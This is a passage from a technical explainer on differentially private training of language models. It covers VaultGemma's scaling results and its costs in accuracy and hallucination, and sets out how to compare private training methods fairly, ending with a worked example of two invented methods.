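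A developer who copies the recipe for ordinary training therefore wastes most of the computation. McKenna and colleagues compared their optimised plan for training on data from 10 million people with three others that each used 10¹⁹ operations. One trained a 335-million-weight model with batches of 1,295, close to what the ordinary rules suggest. Another trained a 4.5-million-weight model with batches of 283,061, as a privacy specialist might. The optimised plan matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation, and matched the 335-million-weight plan with less than a hundredth.

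McKenna and colleagues trained every model with batches of 1,024 and assumed that a larger batch with the same noise-batch ratio would do about as well or slightly better. But when they tested this on the smallest model at a ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, the loss rose from 3.59 with batches of 128 to 4.06 with batches of 8,192. They ruled out the learning rate as the cause and found no software error, but couldn't explain the result. The differences were small among the largest batches, so the method's predictions may still hold for the batch sizes that private training uses.

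### What the zero-noise runs measure

McKenna and colleagues describe their zero-noise runs as corresponding to non-private training, but these runs still used per-example clipping with a threshold of 1, which shortened most gradients. Comparing them with the noisy runs therefore measures only the harm from noise. Measuring the harm from clipping would require a third set of runs with neither clipping nor noise, which the study didn't include.

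The zero-noise runs give some indirect evidence that clipping alone leaves the general shape of the scaling law intact. The best learning rate was 2⁻⁷ for every model size. The best model size and the best number of tokens grew in roughly equal proportion as computation increased, as they do in ordinary training. However, the clipped models needed more tokens per weight than the ordinary rule predicts. McKenna and colleagues attribute this to their batch size, which was too large for efficient ordinary training. That is plausible, but without unclipped runs for comparison, we can't rule out that clipping also contributed.

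Noise changes the shape much more, even when it gives hardly any protection. Training at ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal guarantee against someone trying to learn whether a record was in the data, but the best number of tokens per weight at that level was closer to the value for ε = 1 than to the value without noise.

### VaultGemma's results

VaultGemma's developers refined this method before training their billion-weight model. For each combination of model size and noise, they tried seven learning rates and fitted a parabola to the final losses to estimate the best rate. They also trained separate runs of five lengths, because the loss partway through a long run is higher than the loss a shorter run with its own schedule would reach. VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of the refined method's prediction.

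That is strong evidence that developers can plan private training by loss. It isn't evidence that the private model is close to an ordinary one, because the prediction already includes the cost of privacy. The benchmark scores in *VaultGemma* show how large that cost may be:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
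| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* compares the model's usefulness with that of non-private models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma is 3 points behind Gemma 3 on questions about social situations, but its score on factual questions is less than a third of Gemma 3's. A single loss value may not reflect how weak a model is on factual questions, because it averages over all the words in a text, most of which don't depend on knowing a particular fact.

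VaultGemma's developers also looked for memorised training text. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or nearly exact copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested produced some.

Later work still uses VaultGemma as the main example of private pretraining. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first billion-weight language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. That paper privately fine-tunes an existing large code-completion model, which takes less compute than private pretraining. Private fine-tuning protects only the new data, so it doesn't remove personal details the model may have memorised during ordinary pretraining.

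### Errors that the loss hides

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* tested whether private models also state more falsehoods. Each model wrote Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another language model split the text into single claims and checked them against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the article supports.

| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
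|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| 231 on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| 250 chosen at random | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but is larger, so like Gemma 3, it isn't an exact match, and privacy may not account for the whole gap. The most striking result is on the science articles, where VaultGemma and GPT-2 scored about the same. Those articles all date from after 2020, so GPT-2, released in 2019, wasn't trained on them, while VaultGemma's training data probably included them.

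The fine-tuning experiments provide a cleaner comparison because the same model was trained with and without privacy. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. For the articles on AI, it scored 32.9 before fine-tuning and 37.7 after fine-tuning without privacy. With privacy, it scored 33.8 at ε = 16 and 31.6 at ε = 8. Although the training loss fell steadily at ε = 8, the model was no more accurate on this subject than before fine-tuning.

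A developer who compares models only by their loss can choose the less accurate one. On the science articles, the private model at ε = 16 often had a lower perplexity, which falls as the loss falls, but the non-private model got more facts right.

Five graduate students also rated a sample of the claims about AI. Among the better articles, the source supported 32% of the private model's claims and 54% of the non-private model's. The automatic checker often disagreed with the students about individual claims, so its scores are less precise than reported. Still, the private model scored lower by both methods.

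A further experiment suggests that noise is the cause. The researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 epochs with a clipping threshold of 1. With clipping but no noise, the pretrained model still learned facts that occurred once per epoch. At ε = 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per epoch. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times in total. These frequencies and ε values apply only to this small dataset, because a run with VaultGemma's batch size needs much less noise relative to the gradient for the same ε.

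Private training also made the models spread their probabilities for the next word over more options, which makes a wrong name or date more likely. In some settings, a private model therefore states something false in place of a fact it failed to learn, rather than leaving the fact out.

### Tests for comparing private methods

A paper that proposes a new private training method usually includes a table in which the method outperforms older ones. Whether the table shows that the method is better depends mostly on how the comparison was set up.

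#### Equal privacy and equal computation

Two methods with the same ε can protect different units of data. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but its developers' sampling could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a text that occurs in seven sequences, the simplest bound multiplies ε by seven, from 2 to 14, and makes δ much larger. A method that protected whole documents at ε = 4 might therefore offer more privacy than a comparison of the two ε values suggests.

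How batches are sampled also matters. The standard analysis assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record has the same independent chance of entering each batch, but most software shuffles the data and goes through it in order. Shuffling uses every record exactly once per epoch. With Poisson sampling, a record misses an entire epoch of 100 batches with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an observer can't be sure that it was used.

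Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that shuffling and Poisson sampling can give substantially different privacy guarantees, and warned against shuffling the data while reporting the ε for Poisson sampling. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* reports that most implementations do this. An audit in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) measured leakage well above the reported ε for several settings, mainly those with small batches and little noise.

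This mistake can change which method looks better, because a method with an understated ε adds too little noise for the privacy it claims. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) compared Poisson sampling with shuffling, with the noise set correctly for each. Poisson sampling gave better models when ε was low, and shuffling was slightly better when ε was high. The paper's version of Poisson sampling pads small batches and trims large ones to a fixed size. VaultGemma's developers adopted it and found that padding made up less than 2% of each batch.

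Two training runs with the same ε and δ can still differ in privacy. Each run satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and runs that share one pair can differ in the others. McKenna and colleagues fixed ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁸ and changed only the batch size and the noise that goes with it. Some settings gave almost the same loss but made it much easier to tell whether a record was in the training data. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) therefore proposes judging methods by measured leakage as well as by ε and model quality.

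A fair comparison also requires equal computation. Larger batches lower the noise-batch ratio, so a method that uses ten times as much computation may perform better for that reason alone.

#### Tuned baselines and repeated runs

A new method often looks better because its developers tuned it and left the old one at its default settings. DP-SGD is especially easy to put at a disadvantage this way. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) found that the best learning rate for DP-SGD is proportional to ε, while the best rate for methods like DP-Adam hardly depends on ε. If 0.8 is best for DP-SGD at ε = 8, then about 0.1 is best at ε = 1. Anyone who keeps 0.8 at every ε will find that DP-Adam performs better at strict privacy levels. When both were tuned at each level, they performed about equally well.

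Needing less tuning is still an advantage, because each trial on the private data uses up some privacy. *DC-SGD* (2025), which adjusts the clipping threshold automatically, compared methods with and without counting this privacy loss. When the loss was counted, methods with fewer settings to try did better. Most papers don't count it, so a fair comparison has to state whether it does.

Tuning on a smaller model saves some resources, but only if the small model has the right amount of noise. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) showed why. Under clipping alone, the usual rules for carrying a learning rate from narrow networks to wide ones needed only a small adjustment, but they failed once noise was added. By the measure that matters for these rules, the noise in a layer grows with the square root of the layer's width, while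 the clipped gradient stays about the same size. A trial network with layers a quarter as wide therefore needs twice the noise to behave like the full one. With that correction, learning rates from small private networks worked about as well as rates tuned directly on large ones.

Chance affects results more in private training than in ordinary training because the privacy noise adds to the other sources of variation. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, re-ran 11 methods for private image classification that claimed record results. Their results were consistent with all 11 papers in the original settings, but only 7 methods fully delivered the promised improvement with other datasets or networks. Some of the papers whose methods fell short had reported a single run. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend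 repeating each comparison and testing the paired differences statistically, although a private epoch can take 10 to 30 times as long as an ordinary one.

#### Clipping and noise separately

Comparing four runs can show where a private training method loses accuracy: one with neither clipping nor noise, one with clipping only, one with noise only, and one with both. The noise-only run should add the same amount of noise as the private run so that the two are comparable. A large drop in accuracy with clipping alone suggests clipping bias, which more data won't remove, while a large drop from noise alone should shrink with more records.

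Only the run with both clipping and noise protects people's data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned several models, including VaultGemma, and tried to extract the fine-tuning text. Clipping made extraction harder in some models but not in others. About 45% of the text that occurred 50 times could be extracted from VaultGemma, both with clipping alone and with no protection. Adding noise reduced extraction much more, but it also lowered quality more. VaultGemma's private pretraining evidently does not protect data that a developer later uses to fine-tune it without privacy.

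#### Results by subgroup

An average can rise while accuracy for a small group falls, as happens to the minority under clipping in the three-point example, so comparisons should report accuracy for each group. These comparisons also depend on tuning. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) re-examined a variant of DP-SGD designed to reduce gaps in accuracy between groups, which its developers had tested with only one choice of settings. Over a wide range of settings, the variant matched or improved on DP-SGD in accuracy and fairness more often than not, but it wasn't reliably better. Tuning both methods also changed which datasets the variant helped on.

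#### Whether the theorem covers the experiment

A convergence theorem supports a training method only if the theorem's assumptions hold when people run the method. If the proof assumes that no gradient is longer than the clipping threshold, the developers should report what share of the gradients they clipped. If it assumes symmetric gradients, as the proof for automatic clipping does, they should check whether their gradients are symmetric. A proof that holds only for high thresholds gives little support to a method run with a threshold of 0.1.

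*Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates and Differential Privacy* (2025) introduces Clip21-SGD2M, which combines error feedback with two kinds of momentum and has a convergence guarantee that doesn't assume bounded gradients. In the private experiments, ordinary clipped SGD was marginally more accurate on a convolutional network, and Clip21-SGD2M was more accurate on a simpler one. When accuracy is this close, a proof that covers the experiment is a fair reason to prefer a method, because it gives some protection against data on which the other method would settle at the wrong point.

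### Two invented methods

Suppose we compare two methods for private image classification on the same 50,000 images at ε = 3. Method A has a proof that its gradient norm goes to zero, and it reaches 71.0% accuracy. Method B has no such proof and reaches 72.4%. Each accuracy comes from a single run.

The code for B shuffles the data but reports the ε for Poisson sampling, and its developers tried 60 settings while A's tried 5. A careful reader repeats the comparison using Poisson sampling for both methods, with the same δ, unit of privacy and amount of computation, and tunes each method by trying 20 settings on public images. Over five pairs of runs, A averages 71.2% and B averages 72.0%, with B ahead by 1.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 points. The average lead of 0.8 points is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the five differences had been 3.0,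 −1.2, 0.4, 2.1 and −0.3, the average would still be 0.8, but it would be only about as large as its standard error, and the reader could not say which method was better.

The proof of A's published guarantee requires a second threshold at least three times as high as the first, but A's published accuracy is for equal thresholds. With thresholds that the proof covers, A reaches 70.1% accuracy.

The separate runs, at the published thresholds, explain where the accuracy goes:

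| Run | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Clipping only | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| Noise only | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Clipping and noise | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Clipping and noise, rarest class | 52% | 41% |

Clipping alone lowers A's accuracy by 1 point and B's by 4.5 points. Noise alone lowers A's accuracy by 8 points and B's by 4, because A stores information from earlier steps and needs more noise to hide it. For these 50,000 images at ε = 3, B is the better choice if overall accuracy matters most. A's proof doesn't change that, because noise limits A here and the proof doesn't reduce the noise.

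A larger dataset could change which method does better. If the points lost to noise fell in proportion to the noise, reducing the noise by a fifth would gain A 1.6 points and B 0.8, which would close the gap. In long runs, the required noise is inversely proportional to the number of records, so about 62,500 images would be enough to do this. With 100,000 images, A should lead by about 1.2 points. If B still led at that size, its clipping bias would matter less than it appears to in the table.

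The existing results on the rarest class might change the verdict. If the images were medical scans and the rarest class a serious disease, an 11-point advantage for A on that class could outweigh B's 0.8-point advantage overall, provided that A's advantage was consistent across all five pairs of runs. An audit that found B leaking more than ε = 3 allows would also be a reason to reconsider, because B would then need more noise. A stronger convergence theorem for A would matter less than either of these findings, unless it also showed how to run A with less noise.
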